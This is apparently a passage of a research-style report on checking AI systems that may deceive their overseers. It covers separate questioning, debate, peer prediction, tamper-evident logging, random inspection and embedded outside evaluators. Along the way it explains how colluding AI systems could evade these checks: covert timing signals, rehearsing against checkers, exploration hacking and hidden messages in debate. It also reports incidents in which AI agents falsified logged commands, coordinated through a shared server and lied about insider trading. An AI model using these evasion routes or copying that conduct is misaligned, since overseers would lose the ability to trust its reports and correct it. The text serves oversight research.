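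The last column of the table also describes a deceiver that has rehearsed on the first checker but not the second. If it can rehearse on both, using different checkers only makes its search longer. At these rates, the deceiver would need about 70 attempts for a 95% chance of finding a wording that fools two checkers from one family, 90 for checkers from different families and 300 for independent ones. A system that can make thousands of attempts would succeed in every case. Keeping the second checker secret and out of the deceiver's reach may therefore help more than choosing one from a different developer.

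Overseers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look the same as correct ones. A successful deception would probably produce this consistent kind of error, since a checker that believes an update is safe will also deny that it is dangerous.

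Testing with known faults would reveal more, but it is limited by the same shortage of data as estimating *c* from past performance. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently.

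## Questioning AI systems separately so that false accounts conflict

In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders falsely accuse a woman of meeting a lover in a garden. Daniel separates the elders and asks each one which tree he saw the couple under. One names a mastic tree and the other an oak. They had agreed on the accusation but not on the tree, and neither could hear the other's answer.

An overseer could question AI systems in the same way, and computer scientists have worked out conditions under which this catches liars. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) describes a verifier with limited computing power who questions two "provers" with unlimited computing power. The provers want the verifier to believe a claim, which may be false. They can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once questioning starts, they can't communicate or see each other's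 questions. The paper compares them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and must defend it in separate rooms.

Questioning AI systems separately is useful for oversight because it can work even when the overseer is less capable than the systems.

### A false claim about four points

Four points, A, B, C and D, are joined by six lines, one between each pair. Two provers claim to have coloured the points with three colours so that no line has the same colour at both ends. The claim must be false, because with only three colours at least two of the four points share a colour, and a line joins them.

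The verifier can ask each prover about only one point per round. It picks one of the six lines at random. Half the time it asks both provers about the same end and expects the same colour. Otherwise it asks each prover about a different end and expects different colours. A prover who hears "What colour is B?" cannot tell which test the verifier is running. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (2019) credits this pair of tests to Richard Cleve and his co-authors.

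The liars have two options:

- **They use the same colouring.** At least one line then has matching ends. The verifier picks that line one time in six and asks about different ends half the time, so it catches them with probability 1/12.
- **They give different colours for at least one point.** The verifier asks both provers about that point in one round out of eight, so it catches them with probability at least 1/8.

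The first option is better for the liars, so the best of them get caught with probability 1/12 per round. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) point out in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* that choosing at random between prepared plans doesn't help, because a random mixture does no better than the best plan in it. In *Quantum Coloring Games on Complete Graphs*, Bolduc and Jennings (2026) solved the game for any number of points and colours, and their formula also gives 1/12.

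The liars pass all 50 rounds with probability (11/12)⁵⁰, or about 1.3%. Provers with a valid colouring would pass every time. If the verifier didn't already know that the claim was false, 50 passes would give a likelihood ratio of about 77 in its favour, and 100 passes about 6,000.

In the earlier examples, a deceiver who controlled every channel could always make them agree, so the likelihood ratio could never exceed 1/*c*. Here the deceiver can write both provers' plans and still fail, because no plan passes both tests. The limit depends instead on the chance that the provers can communicate. If that chance is 5%, the ratio after 50 passes falls from 77 to about 16, and more rounds cannot raise it above 20.

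Provers who can talk never get caught, even if they send only one yes-or-no signal per round. The first prover answers red for A or C and blue for B or D, and signals whether its point was in the first pair (A or B) or the second (C or D). If the second prover's point is in the same pair, it uses the same colour rule. If not, it answers green. Their answers then match if they have the same point and differ otherwise.

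Checking a larger claim takes more questions. If a network has 1,000 lines and only one has ends of the same colour, the verifier has a 1 in 2,000 chance per round of catching liars who share a colouring. It would need about 8,700 rounds to reduce their chance of escaping detection to 1.3%.

### What separation adds in theory

A single prover can convince a limited verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that ends within a moderate number of moves.

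Several separated provers can do the same for a class called NEXP. When the answer to one of these problems is yes, there is a proof that a computer could check step by step, but it may be exponentially long. An example of such a proof is a three-colouring of a network with 2¹⁰⁰ points, where a short program computes which points are joined by lines. No computer could store the colouring, let alone check all of it. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and, researchers believe, much more.

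Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved the result for NEXP. They suggest thinking of the provers' answers as entries in a very long proof that the verifier can check quickly. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard, so there is no fixed proof to check. With two provers, the verifier can put all its questions to the first and then repeat one of them, chosen at random, to the second. The second prover doesn't know what else the first has heard, so if the first has been adapting its answers, their answers will sometimes conflict.

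Ben-Or and colleagues also proved that using more than two provers doesn't extend the range of claims that the verifier can check. This suggests that an overseer should make sure two systems are properly separated before it consults a third.

### Copies of one model

Using two copies of one model doesn't defeat the method, even though each copy can work out what the other would do. In the theory, the provers may share a complete plan and an endless list of random numbers, and the verifier still catches them. Shared errors make copies of a model weak as independent checkers, but they don't defeat this method either, because two provers with the same false belief still have to give answers that fit together.

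Separate questioning fails if the systems have a hidden way to exchange messages. Physicists can rule this out. *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020) describes a three-colouring test in which the provers are so far apart, and must answer so quickly, that even a signal at the speed of light would arrive too late. This won't work for language models because they answer too slowly. In the ten seconds a model might take to answer, light travels three million kilometres, so the two copies would have to be about eight times as far apart as the Earth and the Moon.

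An overseer has to find and close the routes through which AI systems could communicate, which is difficult, as OpenAI discovered when its isolated agents exchanged messages through a shared server in July 2026. Timing can also carry a message. If the verifier questions the second prover as soon as the first has replied, the first can send the one signal it needs by delaying its reply. Babai and colleagues' remedy is to fix the sender, recipient and time of each message in advance. For AI systems, this would mean holding each answer until a set time.

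*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a stricter kind of separation for an AI system that does research. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the system runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre so that one run can't leave notes there for the next. However, the paper leaves the data centre, and a later system could read it.

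Predictable questions are just as damaging. If the provers know which line the verifier will pick, they can prepare a colouring for that round with the flaw on another line and never get caught. An overseer should therefore separate the systems first, then choose questions at random from a large set, using random numbers the systems cannot read. Having another copy of the same model write the questions would be risky, since the systems being questioned might anticipate them.

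### Questions with no consistency test

The colouring test works because a false claim must produce a contradiction somewhere. Most questions an overseer asks don't guarantee one. If two copies of a model each say that a software update is safe, their answers agree whether or not it is. Asking for details helps only if the questions go beyond what the liars have agreed on, as they did with the elders. The AI agents that lied about insider trading told a story with almost no details to compare.

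Separate questioning may fail to expose a lie when the AI systems are copies with identical weights. Suppose the overseer asks each of two copies which test it ran first, when neither ran any. Each copy may invent the answer that seems most natural, and the same answer may seem natural to both.

Honest systems can also disagree. One copy may misread a question, or describe the same fact at a different level of detail. If two honest copies conflict on 5% of questions, they have only about an 8% chance of answering 50 questions without a conflict. The overseer therefore can't treat one conflict as proof of lying, and has to know how often honest copies disagree.

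The overseer can recover part of the method by choosing questions whose answers constrain each other. It could ask one copy which functions the update changes and ask the other what the monitoring program will record after a particular event, then run the code. A false account would have to fit both the other copy's answer and the program's behaviour. The more the questions depend on things the overseer can observe, the closer this comes to the colouring test.

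The copies need to stay apart throughout such an interview. In the colouring test, the provers can talk between rounds without improving their chances in the next one, because planning can't produce a colouring that doesn't exist. But liars can usually make a false story about a software update consistent, and each break in the questioning gives them a chance to do so.

### Debate

Debate is meant to make up for the missing consistency test by giving one system a reason to find the other's errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in short turns and a human judge decide which gave the more truthful and useful information, with one system's gain being the other's loss. In the update example, a critic would be rewarded for convincing the overseer that the update is unsafe. The overseer would have to recognise the fault when the critic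 pointed it out, but wouldn't have to find it.

The theory of debate closely follows the theory of provers. With ideal players, ordinary debate lets a limited judge settle any problem in PSPACE, as a single prover does. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how work at OpenAI in 2019 added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a separate copy of its opponent. Buhl and colleagues note that this extends debate to NEXP. Cross-examination also makes it harder for a debater to change the sense of a word partway through the debate, because the copy doesn't know which sense the debater now needs.

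In practice, a dishonest debater may give a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by penalising fragile arguments. Suppose a debater, Alice, says that two-thirds of the published papers support her claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If she is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be bad, so her opponent, Bob, has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. If she instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, Bob can win by pointing out that a single bad paper would overturn her claim.

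This rule works badly for software approval. The statement "none of these 300 files weakens the monitoring" is fragile because a single exception makes it false. An honest author would need a less fragile argument for the same conclusion, and one may not exist.

Li and colleagues prove that the honest strategy is best for each debater, whatever the other does, but the proof assumes that the debaters want to win. If Bob would rather see the update approved, he can challenge a sound part of Alice's argument and lose on purpose. Debate therefore assumes that the systems do not collude, whereas the colouring test works even if they do, provided they can't communicate during a round.

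### Whether debate works in practice

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. They then had the model also play a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

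The author and the critic shared the same weights, so copies of one model can learn to oppose each other. Without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time, whatever the quality of the solution. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a good explanation.

Evidence on human judges is modestly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief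 about the topic. Hearing from a single AI adviser brought no improvement.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When several copies of one model discussed a case, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

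In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together, rather than compete, to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence for it. Non-expert AI judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. This may be a better way to use honest models that make different mistakes, but it would be a poor defence against collusion, because two systems trying to get a false claim accepted could report that they agreed.

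None of these experiments tested debaters trying to help each other deceive the judge. In the closest test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the model to be misaligned. Training still improved its accuracy, and debate did better than training without a critic. But a model following a prompt may be easier to retrain than one hiding its aims.

Such a model could exploit the fact that it plays both sides. The two rewards in the Google experiment always add up to the same total, so the model gains nothing overall by exposing itself. Training still makes it compete by reinforcing each role's winning arguments, but it can reinforce only arguments that the model tries. If the critic never mentions a kind of fault, it never learns that doing so would be rewarded. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. They also warn that an AI trained to imitate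 human judges could collude with the system it is judging.

Debate also gives the systems a new way to communicate. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that a debater can hide information in small, harmless-looking changes to its statements and still win with a correct answer, and that the amount hidden can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose comparing statements across several rounds to look for a persistent bias, which limits this technique but doesn't guarantee that no hidden information remains. An overseer who publishes debate transcripts where other AI systems can read them may therefore be passing on hidden messages.

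### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a system when its report helps to predict what other systems will report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005 for questions whose true answer nobody will ever learn. When two observers report honestly on the same thing, each report helps to predict the other, and a made-up report will usually predict less well.

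Suppose two AI checkers examine a software update separately. As in the earlier calculations, one update in ten is unsafe, and an honest checker approves 95% of safe updates and 10% of unsafe ones. Before either reports, there is a 13.5% chance that the second checker will object. If the first objects, that chance rises to 61.7%, because the objection is evidence of a real fault. The first checker's score is:

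score = log(probability of the second report, given the first) − log(probability of the second report beforehand)

The table gives the scores, using natural logarithms, for a checker that has found a fault and is deciding what to report.

| Its report | Average score if its partner is honest | Score if its partner has agreed to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | +0.62 | −0.81 |
| Approves | −0.47 | +0.08 |

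A checker does better by objecting to a lie if its partner is honest, but by joining the lie if its partner is going to approve it anyway. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes this weakness of the method. Truth-telling is stable, in that no system gains by abandoning it alone, but other arrangements are stable too. In some of them the reports carry no information, and the systems can do at least as well as they would by telling the truth.

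In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted the method to language models. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, with and without seeing another model's answer. The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody gave it the correct answers. Small models that judged the answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

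The theorems in the paper cover a participant that deceives alone but, as Qiu and colleagues state, not collusion. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured honesty when there was a single deceiver, but favoured deception once deceivers made up half the group. With a much weaker expert, the scores still favoured honesty when the group was evenly split, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. These deceivers were only following instructions to deceive. Systems that could agree on the details of a lie would predict each other better and might score higher.

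*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI evaluators. The evaluators earn rewards for agreeing with one another, and the model they evaluate learns to satisfy the majority. If most of the evaluators colluded, the model would learn to satisfy the colluders.

Checkers can settle on a false answer even without contacting each other. If both receive the author's description of the update, each can predict the other's report by repeating the description, without reading the code. The scores would then reward them for ignoring their own findings. The checkers still need related material, because the method works only if what one sees is a clue to what the other sees. The overseer has to ensure that the update itself is the only link between the two reports.

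## Checks that the monitored system and its developer do not control

Separate questioning still relies on answers from the systems under suspicion, so an overseer can also look for evidence that those systems could not influence. Sometimes the evidence must also be beyond the developer's influence, because an honest company that a model has misled will repeat the model's false account to everyone who relies on the company.

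### Contact that the overseer starts

The simplest check is for the overseer to phone the supposed sender of an approval request, using a number from another source, such as a staff list. The victims at Peregrine and Arup used contact routes that the fraudsters had supplied, which a call-back avoids. The check works even against a perfect imitation of a colleague's voice, because the overseer reaches the real colleague.

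The call establishes only what the colleague believes. If she has read nothing but the system's description of the update, she will honestly repeat it, so the overseer should ask what she examined rather than whether she approves. The overseer also has to get her phone number from a source the system cannot edit. A call takes a few minutes, but it may delay a decision for hours if nobody answers, and people under pressure are tempted to skip it. A fixed rule that nothing goes ahead before the call takes that choice away from them.

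Auditors' detailed rules for contacting a company's customers directly grew out of a fraud. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had reported about $19 million of inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had checked paperwork that the fraudsters had produced, but had not written to the customers or visited the warehouses. The next year the American accounting profession made both steps normal practice.

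The current US rules on confirmation are in AS 2310, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The board adopted it in September 2023, and it applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Its main requirements are:

- The auditor must keep control of the process. The auditor, not the company under audit, chooses what to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies.
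- For cash held by others and for money that customers owe, the auditor should normally get confirmation from the outside party or look directly at that party's records.
- The auditor must follow up missing replies and consider whether somebody could have intercepted or altered the replies that arrive.
- A request that asks for an answer only if the recipient disagrees does not provide enough evidence by itself.
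- If another firm carries the messages, the auditor must consider whether the company under audit could override that firm's controls.

An overseer of AI systems could adopt nearly all of this. The system that wrote a software update should not choose which test results the overseer sees, forward the overseer's question to a colleague, or deliver the colleague's reply. The rule about silence is just as useful, because if an approval process treats a colleague's silence as consent, the overseer cannot tell whether she had no objection or never received the question.

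AS 2310 protects messages between the auditor and the bank, but it does not ensure that the person who answers is honest. Investigators say a bribed bank employee issued some of Wirecard's certificates. If a request had reached only that employee, the reply would have been another false certificate. The auditor can reduce this risk by writing to a department that keeps its own records. Confirmation also requires fees, staff time and days of waiting, which are a small burden for an annual audit but a large one for a company that approves hundreds of updates a day.

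### Records that the monitored system cannot rewrite

The overseer also needs records, because the colleague may not remember exactly what she saw and an AI system's own account is easy to fake. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), David Rein of METR argues that companies should treat everything an AI system outputs, including its written reasoning, as untrusted. He also argues that they should protect the software that records and displays this output as carefully as their most sensitive systems. He notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning, but that such evidence helps only while agents cannot interfere with the recording.

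The basic protection is separate logging. A component outside the agent's environment records what the agent does and sends the record to a machine where the agent has no permission to change or delete files. In the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents realised that they could edit log files inside their own environment, but correctly concluded that those files were not the real record. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent altering its transcript afterwards, although they could not rule it out.

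The small falsifications that were found, in about 7% of the transcripts, misreported commands as the commands ran. Protected storage doesn't correct entries that were false when recorded, so the component that observes the system needs as much protection as the storage.

Append-only storage lets anyone add an entry but lets nobody change an old one. A common design uses a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before:

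*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000 entries, fingerprints 500 to 1,000 change. An overseer who has kept a copy of fingerprint 1,000 somewhere else can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches the copy. The design reveals tampering but does not prevent it. It needs the outside copy because a person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint.

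A sender creates a digital signature for a statement with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. For example, a signature on the message "all tests passed" proves that the message came from the test server, but the tests may never have run the monitoring code. If the agent has permission to use the server's signing service, the signature doesn't even distinguish the server's statements from the agent's. Signatures therefore remove impersonation as a shared cause, but not lies, mistakes or careless signing.

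Keeping complete records is also expensive, mostly because somebody has to read them. Many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), and the three investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days to have AI agents analyse them. Those agents had all the weaknesses of other AI checkers. Companies may also have a legal duty to delete personal data, which is difficult in a log designed to be permanent.

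### Random inspection

An overseer who cannot read every record can read a random few thoroughly. The overseer should choose them after the work is finished, using random numbers that the system cannot predict. Random inspection has a major advantage over staged tests, which models can often recognise. The system is doing an ordinary task, so nothing in the task can reveal whether it will be inspected later.

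Random inspection is a good defence against habitual deception but a poor one against a system that waits for a single important update. If inspectors examine one update in ten at random and always find the fault, a system that deceives in one update has a 90% chance of escaping detection, while one that deceives in ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

In the earlier calculation with a 5% chance of a deceiver, about 738 of every 1,000 updates received four confirmations, and five of those updates were unsafe. If inspectors chose 50 of the 738 at random, the sample would have only about a 30% chance of including any of the five. They would need to examine about 330 to raise that chance to 95%. But if only 40 of the 738 touched the monitoring code, and all five unsafe updates were among them, inspecting those 40 would find all five. An overseer should therefore inspect every update that could do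 the most damage and choose at random among the rest.

Physical facts are good things to inspect because software can falsify a reading more easily than it can change what the reading measures. An engineer who wants to know whether an update has weakened the monitoring could set off a harmless event that ought to raise an alarm, then see whether the alarm sounds. She can do this without trusting anyone's description of the code, though she still has to trust that the event was typical and that nobody warned the system she was coming. A site visit also shows only the conditions on that day.

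Inspection takes expert time, which the overseer is already short of. If a thorough review of one update takes a day, 40 reviews take one person eight working weeks. Many claims about software also have no physical counterpart that an inspector could visit.

### Detecting faked measurements from inside the model

If a system controls every measurement that reaches the overseer, the remaining evidence of tampering may be inside the system. Roger and colleagues looked for it there in 2023. They trained a detector to recognize real success from the model's internal activity in easy cases, where they knew nobody had tampered, and then used it to judge harder cases where tampering was possible. But a detector meant to recognize when a diamond is safe, for example, may instead learn to recognize when all the sensors indicate that it is safe, because the two always occur together in the easy cases.

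The best methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets, but did not beat detectors trained on the true answers. A 2025 successor, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, addresses the ambiguity by training several detectors that all fit the known cases but disagree on some new ones, so that at least one may have learned the intended distinction. In an early test on the same benchmark, this method was competitive without using measurements from cases where tampering was possible.

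This approach removes the need to trust any sensor, log or report. But the model remains a common cause, because it produces both the detector's evidence and the false measurements. Both research projects used small artificial problems. The approach also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside overseer can get only from the developer.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can catch errors that everyone at the developer shares. Anthropic has acknowledged that METR's questions during an earlier review of the company's risk assessment exposed internal miscommunication about whether training could have made a model's written reasoning less revealing. Staff had different ideas of what the company was doing, but nobody had lied.

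Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists the weaknesses of that approach. Some of the worst harm could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model cannot reveal those procedures.

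METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. On 15 October, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its employees.

The six members of METR's team use Anthropic's laptops, offices and internal tools, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment staff, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian press article that quotes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR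 may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its protocols include disclosure periods, under which it can ask assessors to delay publication. The assessors work under different conditions:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
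|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can examine | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff can | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Material in preset categories | Confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on unreleased models |
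| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether they think redactions were justified | How redactions and refusals affect their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests, and the staff who take part need OpenAI's approval. The full, unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management but still part of OpenAI.

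METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets the priorities within it. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks much like contract work.

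Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it breaks a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give the same employee-level access that Anthropic was offering. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's access as "scoped" and emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

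Conversations with staff are the most contested point. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. The team can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it another way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees show evaluators their blind spots. She also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

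These restrictions matter a good deal for multi-channel deception because informal conversations can give the evaluator evidence that neither the model nor management selected, such as an employee's mention of a discarded log over lunch. If every conversation needs approval and every statement needs an official attestation, employees are no longer a channel separate from the company.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. The social ties could make METR's staff more charitable toward Anthropic, but they would not help a model forge evidence. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is the more serious weakness, since it could cut off METR just when METR began to report bad news. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank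 examination, but governments give bank examiners legal powers for that reason, and METR has no such powers.

### What the Hugging Face investigators depended on

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was an early trial of this kind of access. The investigators visited OpenAI three times, and almost everything they examined came from OpenAI.

OpenAI set the dates to cover. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one it had asked for, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the model behind about 95% of the agents, though they could request more data and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

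On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That method would favour agents that had joined the attack and miss agents that had refused. The investigators noted that the set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by the simpler test of whether an agent had used the message board.

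The investigators tested the new set of transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in the set for the agent that wrote each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good check against accidental gaps, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so it could not have shown whether someone had removed the same agents from both. The investigators saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts, and OpenAI attested that there was none.

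OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published account. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators say that any redaction that mattered to their conclusions was mentioned.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they praise OpenAI for setting an excellent precedent.

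The footnote supports Gyges's criticism of access that a company can withdraw, though he was writing about Anthropic. It also shows that the outsiders gained from coming back, because their first reports exposed gaps in the data and filling those gaps substantially changed their understanding. A single visit with a fixed set of files would have produced a more confident but less accurate account.

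### A disagreement that reached the public

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. It bases this partly on claims that the models probably lack a strong ability to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

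On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

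METR's agreement that the risk was low is weak confirmation of Anthropic's and Claude's favourable opinions, because METR's reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the new access began, and had no evidence of their own about the models. Their criticism doesn't have this weakness, because a reader can find a gap in an argument without independent evidence, and Anthropic had no motive to plant one.

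Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the changes after its feedback were minor. The public learned of the disagreement because Anthropic allowed it. The later terms rule out a veto, so disclosing such a disagreement depends less on the company's goodwill.

Redaction can still hide the grounds for a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.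 Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

Readers then have METR's conclusion and a description of what is missing, but cannot check the reasoning. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. She thinks talk of "verifying" companies' claims is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. Publishing more evidence would let other researchers disagree with METR as well as with Anthropic. But some of that evidence would also help competitors or malicious users, and outsiders cannot easily judge how often that is the real reason for a redaction.

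### Mapping shared causes

Every check leaves some shared cause in place, so an overseer needs a way to find which causes remain. The procedure below is based on reliability engineering, where engineers look for the smallest set of faults that would cause a whole plant to fail.

1. Write down the exact claim and the decision that depends on it.
2. Trace each confirmation back to an observation. Note who or what made it, who chose what to look at, and every person or program that carried the result to the overseer.
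3. List the causes that could make each confirmation wrong. Include shared models, documents, permissions, contact details and data suppliers, as well as liars.
4. Put the causes in rows and the confirmations in columns, and mark every confirmation that each cause could falsify.
5. Find the smallest number of causes that together cover every confirmation required for approval. This number, not the number of confirmations, shows how much has to go wrong.
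6. Change the checks to break up the causes that cover the most columns, then draw the table again.

Suppose that the four confirmations of the software update all appear on one approval page. The table might then look like this:

| Cause | System's report | Tests | AI checker | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author supplies misleading text or code | Yes | Yes, it wrote the tests | Yes, through its comments | Yes, if she read only the report |
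| The author can edit the approval page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The author and checker share a blind spot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone else controls the colleague's account | No | No | No | Yes |

Either of the first two causes alone can falsify all four confirmations. Against a dishonest author, four confirmations therefore protect the overseer no better than one.

The overseer can change this in a day or two of work. An engineer who had no part in the update writes tests that exercise the monitoring, stores them where the update's author cannot alter them, and runs them on a separate machine. A checker from another developer reads the code without the comments. The overseer phones the colleague on a number from a protected list and asks her to set off a harmless event and describe the alarm. Each result reaches the overseer directly, not through the approval page.

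The author now controls only its own report. If, as before, 5% of unsafe updates have a deceptive author and each honest channel misses a fault 10% of the time, the chance of four false confirmations is 0.05 × 0.1³ + 0.95 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000145, and the likelihood ratio rises from 16.3 to about 5,600. The true ratio would be lower if the author wrote the fault to be hard to see, because all three honest channels examine the same code or its effects.

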